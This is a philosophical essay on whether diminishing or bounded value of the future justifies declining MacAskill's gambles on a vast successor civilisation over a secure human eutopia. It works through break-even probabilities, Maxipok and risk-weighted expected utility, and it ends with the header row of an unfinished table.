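# Diminishing or Bounded Value of the Future as a Reason Not to Gamble on a Vast Successor Civilisation

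## The choice between a secure human future and a gamble on a vast successor

Philosophers who write about the long-run future sometimes compare a safe future with a gamble on a much larger one. In the safe future, a good human civilisation lasts a very long time but stays modest in size. The gamble has a small or moderate chance of producing a vast successor civilisation, perhaps of artificial minds living around many stars, and ends in human extinction or a worthless successor if it fails. Which option is better depends on how a civilisation's value grows with its size and quality. If a future twice as large is always twice as good, the gamble can be better even when it is unlikely to succeed. If each addition to the future is worth less than the one before (diminishing value), or if the total value can never exceed some ceiling (bounded value), the safe option can be better, even for someone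 with no aversion to risk.

### MacAskill's two gambles

In March 2025, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill quantified the choice in a written online debate, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). Tremlett invited five guests to discuss whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill described a "common-sense eutopia" with a very large population and very high well-being. People can do almost anything they want short of harming others, scientific understanding is complete, war is over, and the Earth is a natural paradise again. But the society never leaves the solar system, and it ends in about five billion years, once the Sun has passed through its red giant phase.

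A civilisation that starts from Earth could eventually affect about 10^22 stars, so it could grow to over 10^22 times the size of this eutopia. MacAskill found it intuitively wrong that common-sense eutopia would capture less than one part in 10^22 of all possible value. He compared a guarantee of common-sense eutopia with a gamble that offers a 1 in 10^22 chance of an ideal society across all the affectable stars and otherwise ends in near-term extinction. He wrote that ranking the gamble higher "seems wild", and he found this the most problematic of all the issues facing classical utilitarianism, the theory that ranks outcomes by their total happiness minus total suffering.

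A gamble with odds of 1 in 10^22 may seem wrong only because the chance of success is so small. Another guest, the AI researcher Tyler John, interpreted the objection as a doubt about fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an astronomically good outcome can be better than the certainty of a decent one. MacAskill replied with an example that had much better odds. It offered a choice between common-sense eutopia for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of a common-sense eutopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. Choosing that gamble also seemed problematic to him, even though 10% is not a tiny chance.

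MacAskill had no rival theory to offer, and said that views on which value diminishes are also "really problematic". He related the subject to impossibility theorems, which prove that no theory can satisfy every condition that seems compulsory. John objected that it would be odd if a basic part of morality were a rule on which 10^12 people are a great thing and any more add nothing. MacAskill did think that someone can reject the idea that value rises in step with the number of happy people and still hold that far more is at stake in the future than in the present century.

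Five months later, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse returned to the question in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay published by Forethought, where MacAskill is a senior research fellow. The accompanying summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, again compares a sure utopia of this kind with a gamble that offers a 10% chance of a truly best-case future and a 90% chance of extinction. Their intuitions strongly favoured the sure utopia, but they now judged those intuitions mistaken, partly because a single unnoticed moral error could remove most of the value of even a pleasant future, and partly because the theories on which a solar-system society comes close to the best possible have serious faults. The gambles therefore count against the proportional view, but a theory with diminishing value still has to be defended on other grounds.

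### Expected value and risk neutrality

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which, and by how much. Under an axiology that simply counts happy lives, a world with 3 million of them is 1.5 times as good as a world with 2 million. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds that goodness in this sense does not reflect any particular person's point of view, and that it matters to what people ought to do but need not be the only thing that matters.

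A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a coin toss that leads to an outcome of value 6 on heads and 2 on tails. Its expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, which for this toss is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. A sure 4 and a toss for 8 or 0 have the same expected value. A risk-neutral person ranks prospects by expected value alone, and so is indifferent between all three. A risk-averse person likes the sure 4 best and the toss for 8 or 0 least.

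Calling one future "twenty times as good" as another only makes sense if some outcome has zero value, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 because 0 degrees Celsius is not the absence of heat. Forethought assigns 0 to guaranteed extinction and 1 to a guaranteed "best feasible future", which is at least as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go. Values in between are defined by gambles, so a future has the value 0.3 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. On this scale, anyone who ranks common-sense eutopia above MacAskill's 10% gamble must consider the eutopia 20 times its size less than ten times as good.

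In a footnote to Forethought's essay collection *Better Futures*, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone could rate a fanatical gamble as the more valuable prospect and still accept a prohibition on taking it. They think the rating is strange even if nobody acts on it.

### Why the gamble wins on a linear view

On a linear view, twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. The table values common-sense eutopia at 1 and extinction at 0. It shows the calculations for MacAskill's two gambles and for a case from Forethought that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future.

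| Prospect | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense eutopia for certain | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Eutopia of 20 times the size, or extinction | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Ideal society across all affectable stars, or extinction | 1 in 10^22 | 10^22 | 1 |
| Near-best future, or extinction | 0.001% | about 10^22 | about 10^17 |

The 10% gamble is twice as good as the sure thing. The gamble on all the stars equals the sure thing only if the ideal society is exactly 10^22 times as large and no better per star. But MacAskill's figure was "over" 10^22, and an ideal society would presumably make better use of each star than a merely excellent one. Either correction makes this gamble better than the sure thing.

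Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates the quantities behind these ratios. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, holds roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom supposes that advanced technology could draw 10^42 computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. Each star could then support about 10^25 simulated people. Across all 10^13 stars, that makes about 10^38 people at a time, so each century of delay in settlement loses about 10^38 potential lives. If there were only biological humans, 10^10 around each star would make 10^23 in all.

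Bostrom nevertheless concluded that a civilisation should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades would lose a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while a catastrophe would lose all of it. By Bostrom's estimate, cutting the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On a linear view, a civilisation should therefore choose the safer course when its only drawback is delay.

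MacAskill's choice is different because the safe option keeps civilisation small permanently. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A society that never leaves the solar system fits the second part of that definition. On the linear view, the gap in value between common-sense eutopia and extinction is tiny compared with the value of a future spanning 10^22 stars, so there is very little to lose by gambling. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against reading this as contempt for the smaller future. He remarks that a future with a minute fraction of the best possible value need not be barren or neutral, and that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be an example.

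Bostrom's reasoning assumes that value is "aggregative", which means that one person's welfare never counts for less just because many other happy people exist. Believers in diminishing value deny this. But Bostrom argues that his conclusion would survive even if part of the good were diversity, which increases more and more slowly as a population grows, as long as some other significant part is aggregative enough. For example, suppose that almost everything good about a civilisation has a ceiling, but that one small component, worth a millionth of common-sense eutopia, grows in proportion to size. Across 10^22 stars, that component alone would be worth 10^16 eutopias. Anyone who declines the gamble because of diminishing value therefore has to hold that value diminishes for everything good, or at least for everything that can grow on that scale.

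### What counts as a successor, and what one might be worth

A successor here is any being that takes over the future from present-day humans. It could be an AI system, a population of human minds copied onto computers, or descendants whom evolution or engineering has changed beyond recognition. Whether a being counts as human or as a successor is partly a moral question. Mogensen imagines billions of emulated minds, derived from scans of human brains and with psychologies much like ours, and asks whether they would still be human in some meaningful sense. People who want to conserve what already exists will look for similarity of body and mind, while those who care about which values govern the future may accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for good reasons.

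The guests at Tremlett's symposium ran into this difficulty at once. The motion for debate defined "our" extinction as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world of AI systems without humans could count as survival. Under that definition, Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, because he could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. Greg Colbourn, a campaigner for a moratorium on advanced AI, doubted that such systems would be alive or matter morally, and put the chance at about 90% without a moratorium. They surely disagreed about the technology too, but part of the gap comes from their disagreement over whether AI systems without humans would count as survival.

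Forethought handles the problem through its definition of the zero point. Extinction has value 0 only if humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them. If a valuable successor follows, the outcome is worth more than 0, possibly far more. This matters because a failed gamble may still produce a successor of some value. Suppose someone thinks the vast future is only twice as good as common-sense eutopia, which has value 1. A 10% chance of the vast future and a 90% chance of extinction with no valuable successor is worth 0.2, far less than a sure eutopia. If the other 90% instead brought a smaller successor as good as the eutopia, the gamble would be worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, slightly more than the sure eutopia.

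Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for better artificial successors once they are possible. He assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human afflictions such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. Artificial creatures could also turn finite resources into good lives more efficiently. His argument relies on a principle of beneficence, that people ought to make later generations much better off if they can do so without giving up much themselves, even if their choice changes who those generations are. The process must be voluntary and gradual, with people having artificial offspring or each generation being smaller than the last.

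Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives life its depth. He replies that designers could give artificial creatures whichever imperfections do them most good. The second is that we could perfect human beings instead. He replies that this would probably be harder than starting afresh, and that human bodies would still need a great deal of food and space. The third is that diversity would be lost. He replies that artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain. He grants that a sceptic could instead argue that artificial minds are impossible, that nobody could know whether they had been created, that something in human value is irreplaceable, or that we owe little to future generations. He calls the doubt about artificial minds "very reasonable", especially the doubt that we could know whether we had created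 them.

That doubt makes replacement a gamble, because Shiller assumes what a real decision-maker would have to bet on. Mogensen notes that digital minds could make the future extremely good or extremely bad, since they are easy to copy and may be unlike any mind that biology has produced. He also observes that the values of a misaligned AI that outlived us would be much harder to predict than our own. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend a more cautious role for successors. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. In their view, a successor might hand that value down if some disaster brought us close to extinction, but this argument does not support choosing a successor over a secure human future.

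### Two ways to refuse

One way to argue against the gamble is to deny that the larger future is proportionally better. If a eutopia 20 times the size is only 4 times as good, a 10% chance of it has an expected value of 0.4, compared with 1 for the secure future, so a risk-neutral person would decline the gamble. Lukas Gloor, another participant in the symposium, suggested that common-sense eutopia offers continuity to people alive now, many of whom have no goals that need vast resources, and that a civilisation 20 times the size would not give them 20 times as much of what they want.

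The other way is to accept that the larger future is 20 times as good, but to give a 10% chance of it less than a tenth of the weight of a certainty. Risk-weighted expected utility, a decision theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed, allows this. The discussion below concerns the denial of proportionality, which is a claim about how good very large futures are and does not require special caution about risk.

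## How diminishing or bounded value sets the odds one should accept

A value function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, and its shape determines how likely a gamble must be to succeed before it is worth taking. The size of a civilisation, n, is its total wellbeing measured in common-sense eutopias. MacAskill's solar-system society has size 1, one with 20 times as much wellbeing has size 20, and extinction has size 0. A civilisation of size n has value v(n), with v(0) = 0.

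### Diminishing value with and without a ceiling

Diminishing value is called concave, which means that a civilisation midway in size between two others always has more value than the average of their values. The square root is an example. Sizes 0 and 4 have values 0 and 2, which average 1, while size 2 has a value of about 1.4. Value is bounded if v(n) never exceeds some fixed number, however large n becomes.

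Concave value can grow without bound. The square root of n passes 1,000 when n passes a million, and it exceeds any given number if n is large enough. The logarithm of 1 + n grows far more slowly, gaining the same amount each time 1 + n doubles, but it is also unbounded. The function n/(n + k), where k is a positive constant, is concave and bounded. It approaches 1 without reaching it, and equals one half when n = k. Value can also be bounded without being concave everywhere, for example if it rises faster and faster up to some size and then levels off.

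Economists often use a single family of functions that covers both cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models growth under existential risk, gives a level of consumption C the utility (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where θ (theta) sets how fast the benefits diminish. Utility has no upper limit if θ is 1 or less, and a ceiling of 1/(θ − 1) if θ is greater than 1. With C equal to 1 + n, a θ of 0 gives the linear function n, a θ of 1 gives log(1 + n), and a θ of 2 gives n/(n + 1). The 1 matters because if C were just n, extinction would have a utility of minus infinity for any θ of 1 or more, and no prize could justify even the slightest chance of it. The paper also warns that this use of the formula applies θ, which describes how people spread consumption over time, to humanity's willingness to risk its existence.

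Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, sets out a philosophical version called "bounded total utilitarianism". This view adds up the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, then applies a rising function with an upper limit to the total. Doubling the number of people therefore counts the same as doubling each person's wellbeing.

The argument against the gamble requires that a given amount of extra wellbeing adds less value when there is already a lot of it. This is more controversial than the claim that a second house adds less to a life than the first, which almost everyone accepts. At Tremlett's symposium, Mogensen pointed out that extra resources presumably do less and less good for a fixed population, whereas doubling the population might double the value. MacAskill replied that twice as many people would need twice as many resources, and that technology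 such as indefinite life extension might let even one person's wellbeing rise as fast as their resources.

### The break-even probability

Suppose the secure future has size S, and the gamble leads to a larger future of size L with probability p and to extinction otherwise. The secure future has value v(S). The gamble has the expected value p × v(L) + (1 − p) × 0, which is p × v(L). The two are equal when

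p* = v(S)/v(L).

A risk-neutral person should take the gamble if its chance of success is higher than p*, the break-even probability, and refuse if it is lower. The table gives p* for a secure common-sense eutopia, with S = 1. In the bottom row, the eutopia has value 1/2 and a civilisation 20 times the size has value 20/21, so p* is 0.525.

| Value function | Ceiling? | p* for L = 20 | p* for L = 10^22 |
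|---|---|---|---|
| n (linear) | No | 5% | 1 in 10^22 |
| √n | No | 22% | 1 in 10^11 |
| log(1 + n) | No | 23% | about 1.4% |
| n/(n + 1) | Yes | 52.5% | 50% |

MacAskill's 10% gamble on a eutopia 20 times the size is not worth taking under any of the three concave functions, so one can refuse it without assuming that value has a ceiling. The ceiling becomes important as the prize grows. The minimum acceptable probability of success is almost the same under the square root and the logarithm for L = 20, but differs by a factor of more than a billion for L = 10^22.

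The same formula shows how large a prize must be to justify given odds. For a 10% chance, the prize must be 10 times the size of the eutopia on the linear view, 100 times on the square root and 1,023 times on the logarithm. For a 1% chance, the figures are 100, 10,000 and about 10^30. With the function n/(n + 1), no prize is large enough for either chance, because nothing can be worth more than twice as much as the eutopia.

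Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that if value has no upper limit, then for any sure thing and any probability p, however small, some outcome is worth more than 1/p times as much as the sure thing, so a gamble offering that outcome with probability p has the higher expected value. Diminishing but unbounded value therefore only increases the size of the prize needed to justify a gamble at given odds. If value has a ceiling, p*, the lowest acceptable probability of success, can never fall below the value of the secure future divided by that ceiling, however large the prize.

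This difference is almost as old as the idea of diminishing value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces it to a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in 1713. In a simpler version that Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, yet no sensible person would pay much to play. In the same letter, Cramer suggested either putting a ceiling on the value of money, arguing that 20 million coins would bring no more pleasure than 10 million, or valuing money by its square root, which makes the game worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the logarithm ten years later. But in 1934 Karl Menger noted that the puzzle returns if the prizes are larger. If value is the square root of money, prizes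 of 1, 4, 16 and 64 coins have the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the expected value is infinite again. If value has a ceiling, the expected value stays finite however large the prizes are.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because the reachable universe is finite. If value grows logarithmically, a 1% chance is worth taking only for a prize of about 10^30 eutopias. With 10^22 stars available, each would need to hold over 100 million times as much wellbeing as all of common-sense eutopia. Someone who values the future logarithmically would therefore turn down nearly every gamble with worse odds than 1%, much as if value had a ceiling. Square-root value doesn't have this effect. Forethought excludes concave views without a ceiling from its analysis because it considers them less plausible than bounded ones.

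### Where the ceiling lies

With a vast prize, p* is almost exactly the share of the ceiling that the secure future already reaches. For a common-sense eutopia and the function n/(n + k), that share is 1/(1 + k), which is 50% if k is 1, 10% if k is 9 and 0.1% if k is 999. The exact shape of the curve makes little difference when the prize is this large. The hyperbolic tangent, which Forethought gives as an example of a bounded function, approaches its ceiling much faster than n/(n + k). Scaled so that the eutopia is again halfway to the ceiling, it gives a p* of 50% for L = 20, close to the 52.5% in the table. The shape matters more for small increases. For a civilisation only twice the size, p* is 62.5% with the hyperbolic tangent and 75% with n/(n + k).

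The value of p* depends heavily on how high the ceiling is. Suppose k is 10^12, so that a civilisation has to be a trillion times the size of common-sense eutopia to get halfway to the ceiling. The function is then almost a straight line between sizes 1 and 20, and p* for the eutopia 20 times the size is 5%, as on the linear view. For 10^22 stars, p* is about 1 in 10^12, which is ten billion times the linear figure but still far too low to rule out any gamble people might realistically face. As Forethought points out, a ceiling this high makes a view approximately linear in practice.

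On this function, rejecting MacAskill's 10% gamble requires k to be less than 18, which means common-sense eutopia is more than 1/19 (about 5%) of the way to the ceiling.

At the symposium, Mogensen thought the key question was whether some achievable futures are many orders of magnitude better than the default or the present, rather than the shape of the curve. This could be true even if value is concave and levels off, as long as it levels off "somewhere suitably high up on the scale of value". MacAskill agreed in principle, but he thought that people believe in an upper limit because of common-sense intuition, which implies a limit very low on a cosmic scale. In his view, a common-sense eutopia within the solar system would be more than halfway from zero to that limit. If so, no prize, however large, would justify giving it up for a gamble with worse than even odds.

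Not all the intuitions support such a low ceiling. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi report the common-sense intuition that a 0.1% chance of any future, however good, with painless extinction otherwise, would not be better than a guaranteed utopia of this kind. This requires the utopia to be at least 0.1% of the way to the ceiling, a far weaker condition than 50%. Someone with k = 900 would share the intuition and still accept the gamble on a eutopia 20 times the size, since p* would be 5.1% and the chance of success is 10%. Refusing that gamble because of a ceiling therefore requires intuitions about moderate odds as well as tiny ones.

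Other arguments for a ceiling are even less informative about where it is. Mogensen mentioned that the standard axioms of expected utility theory, when extended in the most natural way to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, require bounded utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1970 that utility must be bounded to avoid the St. Petersburg paradox. Both arguments are compatible with a ceiling at a trillion eutopias. Forethought's *The Saturation View* derives a ceiling from the limited range of possible valuable experiences. This ceiling also prevents tiny chances from having unlimited expected value, but whether a solar-system society would come close to it depends on how wide the range is and how much of it such a society could cover.

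### Risky security, partial failure and a poorer start

The formula so far assumes that the secure future is certain, that a failed gamble is worth nothing, and that the secure future is already excellent. In a real choice, all three assumptions may be false.

A human civilisation that stays around one star for five billion years could still destroy itself. If the secure option has a probability r of ending in extinction before it amounts to anything, its expected value is (1 − r) × v(S), and the break-even probability becomes

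p* = (1 − r) × v(S)/v(L).

If value is n/(n + 1) and L = 20, a risk of r = 20% lowers p* from 52.5% to 42%. MacAskill's 10% gamble would be worth taking only if r were above 81%.

A failed gamble might also leave a middling successor of size M instead of nothing. The gamble is then worth p × v(L) + (1 − p) × v(M), and setting this equal to v(S) gives

p* = (v(S) − v(M))/(v(L) − v(M)).

If the middling successor is half the size of common-sense eutopia, p* falls to 27%. If it is nine-tenths the size, p* is 5.5%, and the 10% gamble is worth taking.

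A ceiling on value is a much weaker reason to hold on to a mediocre future than to a good one. If the secure alternative to a gamble is a long, decent stagnation with a tenth of the eutopia's wellbeing, its value on n/(n + 1) is only 9% of the ceiling. p* is then 9.5%, so the 10% gamble is once again the better choice.

| Situation, with L = 20 | p* if linear | p* for n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain eutopia against extinction | 5% | 52.5% |
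| Secure option has a 20% risk of extinction | 4% | 42% |
| Failed gamble leaves a successor half the size of the secure future | 2.6% | 27% |
| Secure future is a tenth the size of the eutopia | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| All three changes together | 0.15% | 2.8% |

The bounded function does not always require better odds than the linear one, although it does in every row. Suppose the secure option leads to common-sense eutopia but has a 30% risk of extinction. The gamble has a 1% chance of producing a civilisation 20 times the size of the eutopia, and otherwise leads to a successor four-tenths its size, with no chance of extinction. On the linear view, the secure option is worth 0.7 and the gamble about 0.6. If the ceiling is so low that the eutopia is 90% of the way to it, the smaller successor is 78% of the way there. The secure option is then worth 0.63 of the ceiling and the gamble about 0.78,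 so the gamble is better on the bounded view but not on the linear one. This happens because, when the ceiling is low, even a small successor has most of the possible value, and the main drawback of an option is its risk of extinction.

Forethought notes that scale can make up for poor use of resources if value is bounded. A successor civilisation that got only a billionth as much wellbeing from each star as the eutopia does, but settled 10^22 stars, would have a size of 10^13. On a linear view, it would have lost nearly all of the stars' potential value. On n/(n + 1), its value would be almost at the upper bound and about twice that of the eutopia, provided that it contained no suffering. Whether an AI takeover counts as a failed gamble could therefore depend on whether the resulting civilisation has a little value per star or none.

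A bounded value function can also favour the gamble if it is not concave throughout. Some people think that a civilisation's best achievements depend on how its parts fit together, and John pointed out at the symposium that on such views value can rise faster than resources. One example is the function n²/(n² + 400), which rises at an increasing rate at first and reaches half its ceiling at size 20. With this function, p* for a eutopia 20 times the size of the secure future is 0.5%, a tenth of the linear figure. A ceiling favours the secure future only when that future is already on the flattening part of the curve.

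### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

If the ceiling is low enough, choosing by expected value comes close to following Maxipok, Bostrom's rule that anyone pursuing the impartial good should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If every acceptable future has almost exactly the ceiling value and every catastrophe has a value near zero, an option's expected value is roughly the ceiling multiplied by the chance of an acceptable future, so the best option is the one with the highest chance.

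The ceiling also affects which outcomes count as acceptable, and therefore what Maxipok recommends. On a linear view, a society that never leaves the solar system is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, so Maxipok favours even a remote chance of settling the stars. If the ceiling is low, the same society has lost very little of its potential, so guaranteeing it gives a 100% chance of an acceptable outcome, compared with 10% for MacAskill's gamble.

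MacAskill and Assadi reject the rule in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They split the benefit of an action, compared with doing nothing useful, into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if it is avoided. If an action changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, its benefit is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second the gain from making the surviving future better. Maxipok is a reliable guide only if the second term hardly matters. That would be true under Dichotomy, the assumption that possible futures cluster around a value near zero and a single high value, whatever anyone does.

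Their main example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but make the future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. If the ordinary future has a value of 1, the first term is 0.01 and the second is −0.05, so the government would do more harm than good, yet under Maxipok we should create it. A low ceiling on value could reverse this result if the 5% is a loss of wellbeing instead of a loss of value. If value is n/(n + k), a 5% loss of wellbeing reduces value by less than 1% when the future's value would otherwise be more than about 81% of the ceiling, and the world government would then be worth having.

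They discuss bounded value as one of three possible defences of Dichotomy, and find it inadequate. The ceiling would have to lie within a fairly narrow range. If it is too high, surviving futures differ greatly in value and do not form a single cluster. If it is so low that the world is already close to it, survival can add little, and the usual case for giving the far future priority disappears. A bounded view may also behave like a linear one once it takes account of lives elsewhere in the universe. Even if goodness has an upper limit, badness probably has no lower one, so futures could be spread far below zero. Forethought's shorter summary, *Against Maxipok*, presents this asymmetry as the main objection to the defence.

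MacAskill and Assadi add that different groups may divide the resources of space between them. A ceiling makes this less of a problem for Dichotomy, since a fraction of the stars could be enough to get close to the ceiling, but only if the other groups do not use their share to produce something bad. Uncertainty about whether value is bounded is also a problem for Dichotomy, because someone who is unsure should expect a mixture of the two distributions, which will usually include many intermediate futures.

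Not all of these objections apply to someone who only wants to refuse MacAskill's gamble. Maxipok requires almost every surviving future to be near the ceiling, which in the world government example means at least 81% of the way to it. Someone can refuse a 10% chance of a eutopia 20 times the size if the secure future is only about 5% of the way to the ceiling. The ceiling can therefore be too high to justify Maxipok but low enough to justify keeping common-sense eutopia. The objections about the rest of the universe and about unlimited badness are harder to avoid, because they challenge the value function itself and not just the height of its ceiling.

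## Diminishing value and aversion to risk told apart

Someone may turn down MacAskill's gamble on a 10% chance of a eutopia 20 times the size because they doubt that the larger society would be ten times as good, which is a judgement about value. Or they may simply be unwilling to risk extinction for it, which is an attitude to risk.

The difference matters most when people choose for others. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. They agree about how good it would be to reach the summit, how bad a serious injury would be and how likely each is. Three still want to turn back and five want to go on, though none of them is mistaken about value. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone making a choice that could seriously harm others should give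 extra weight to the more cautious among them. But if common-sense eutopia is more than half as good as any possible future, that is equally true for cautious and bold people, and nobody needs to ask how much risk the others would accept.

### Three explanations of one refusal

In economics, risk aversion usually concerns amounts. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of someone who would rather save 10 lives for sure than toss a coin to save either 9 or 11. Both options save 10 lives on average, so this person is averse to risk in the number of lives, but the preference alone does not show why. Economists often call this risk aversion whatever its cause, as Charles Jones does for a parameter in a model of AI risk discussed below. Someone might refuse MacAskill's gamble for at least three reasons.

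Value may diminish with size. With the function n/(n + 1), for example, the break-even probability is 52.5%, so a risk-neutral person refuses.

Alternatively, value could be linear and the person averse to risk in value itself, which Beckstead and Thomas call "pure" risk aversion. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, allows this. It gives each outcome a number, its utility, and ranks prospects by their expected utility. Better outcomes must have higher utility, but an outcome that is 20 times as good need not have 20 times the utility. If an outcome of value v has utility v/(v + 1), which stays below 1 however large v is, the person again needs a 52.5% chance of success.

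The person may also give the probabilities less weight than their face value. In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a risk function r turns each probability into a weight. It starts at r(0) = 0, ends at r(1) = 1 and always rises in between. If a gamble leads to an outcome y with probability p and otherwise to an outcome of zero utility, its risk-weighted expected utility is

r(p)u(y),

where u(y) is the utility of y. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 10% chance has a weight of 1% and a 50% chance a weight of 25%, while a certainty keeps its full weight.

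With more outcomes, the calculation starts from the utility of the worst one and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the weight of the chance of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the total is

u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

The table applies all three explanations to the 10% gamble and to another with a prize ten times larger. In each column, the person takes a gamble if its number is higher than the sure eutopia's.

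| Prospect | Linear value, risk-neutral | Diminishing value, n/(n + 1) | Pure risk aversion, utility v/(v + 1) | Probability weighting, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense eutopia for certain | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% chance of size 20 | 2 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.2 |
| 10% chance of size 200 | 20 | 0.0995 | 0.0995 | 2 |

Someone who weights the probabilities refuses a 10% chance of size 20, which they value at 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, but takes a 10% chance of size 200, which they value at 2. Someone with diminishing value or pure risk aversion refuses both, and would refuse a 10% chance of any prize. The columns for these two explanations are identical, although the two people disagree about whether the larger civilisation is 20 times as good.

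### Why weighting the odds does not rule out long shots

In Buchak's theory, the weight r(p) is above zero for every chance p above zero. If utility has no upper limit, then for any such chance some prize y is large enough to make r(p)u(y) greater than the utility of the secure future. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-million chance has a weight of one in a trillion, so a prize worth more than a trillion eutopias justifies the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that risk-weighting is no better than ordinary expected utility at avoiding recklessness, the readiness to give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one.

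Avoiding it requires a ceiling on utility. Buchak's theory expresses attitudes to risk entirely through r, so Beckstead and Thomas think it more natural to read a ceiling on u as a ceiling on value. On that reading, someone who accepts the theory and thinks that no prize could justify a gamble with a 0.1% chance of success is making a claim about value.

A steeper risk function has more effect in a finite universe. With r(p) = p², a civilisation 10^22 times the size of the eutopia is worth gambling on if the chance of success is above 1 in 10^11. With r(p) = p^10, the chance must be above about 0.6%. But a person with that function would value a coin toss between common-sense eutopia and extinction at less than a thousandth of the value of certain eutopia, which is extraordinarily cautious.

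Some philosophers propose ignoring very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that any future could turn out in countless slightly different ways, each very improbable, so a person who ignored every improbable outcome might have nothing left to evaluate. Their improved version ignores only extreme outcomes, except to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below some threshold. This version rules out gambles with a tiny chance of success, but it does not justify refusing MacAskill's 10% gamble. That would take a threshold above 10%, which would also mean ignoring a 10% risk of extinction.

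Caution about risk does not always favour the human future either. Pettigrew argues that a moderately risk-averse utilitarian should hasten human extinction, because survival brings a small chance of a long and miserable future. His model gives a long happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an equally extreme miserable one a probability of 1 in 10 million. With r(p) = p^1.5, their weights are about 3 and 15 in 100 million, so the miserable future counts for about five times as much despite being 100 times less likely. Pettigrew takes no position on whether to accept this conclusion or reject the utilitarian assumptions behind it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply in *The Monist*, objects that even a strongly risk-averse person might do better to reduce the dangers that future people will face.

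### Choices that separate the explanations

Gambles that end in extinction if they fail are a poor way to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a gamble has probability p of producing a civilisation L times the size of a sure eutopia. A person with linear value and r(p) = p² prefers the gamble if p² × L is greater than 1. A risk-neutral person whose value is the square root of size prefers it if p × √L is greater than 1, which is the same condition. Both therefore break even at the same probability, which is about 22% for a civilisation 20 times the size.

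Their choices differ if failure is not a total loss. Suppose that MacAskill's 10% gamble leads to a successor half the size of the eutopia when it fails. Someone with square-root value accepts the gamble, because it is worth 0.1 × 4.47 + 0.9 × 0.71 = 1.08, slightly more than the sure eutopia, which is worth 1. Someone with linear value and r(p) = p² refuses it, because it is worth only 0.5 + 0.01 × 19.5 = 0.695. Failure is tolerable with square-root value because half a eutopia has 71% of the value of a whole one. With linear value it has only half, and the risk weighting treats the 10% chance of doing better as if it were 1%.

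Attitudes to risk are irrelevant to a choice between certain outcomes, so a sure trade of quality for size tests only how value depends on size. Suppose a society has 20 times the population of common-sense eutopia but a lower level of wellbeing for each person. If value is linear in total wellbeing, this society is better than the eutopia as long as each person has more than 5% of the eutopia's level of wellbeing, since 20 × 5% = 1. Even an extremely risk-averse person who accepts linear value should then prefer it. Now suppose instead that value is the wellbeing of each person multiplied by N/(N + 1), where N is the population as a multiple of the eutopia's. The larger society is then better only if each person has more than 52.5% of the eutopia's level of wellbeing. This is also the chance of success that a risk-neutral person would need for a gamble on 20 times the population at full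 quality.

| Explanation | Lowest acceptable quality, for certain | Lowest acceptable chance, at full quality |
|---|---|---|
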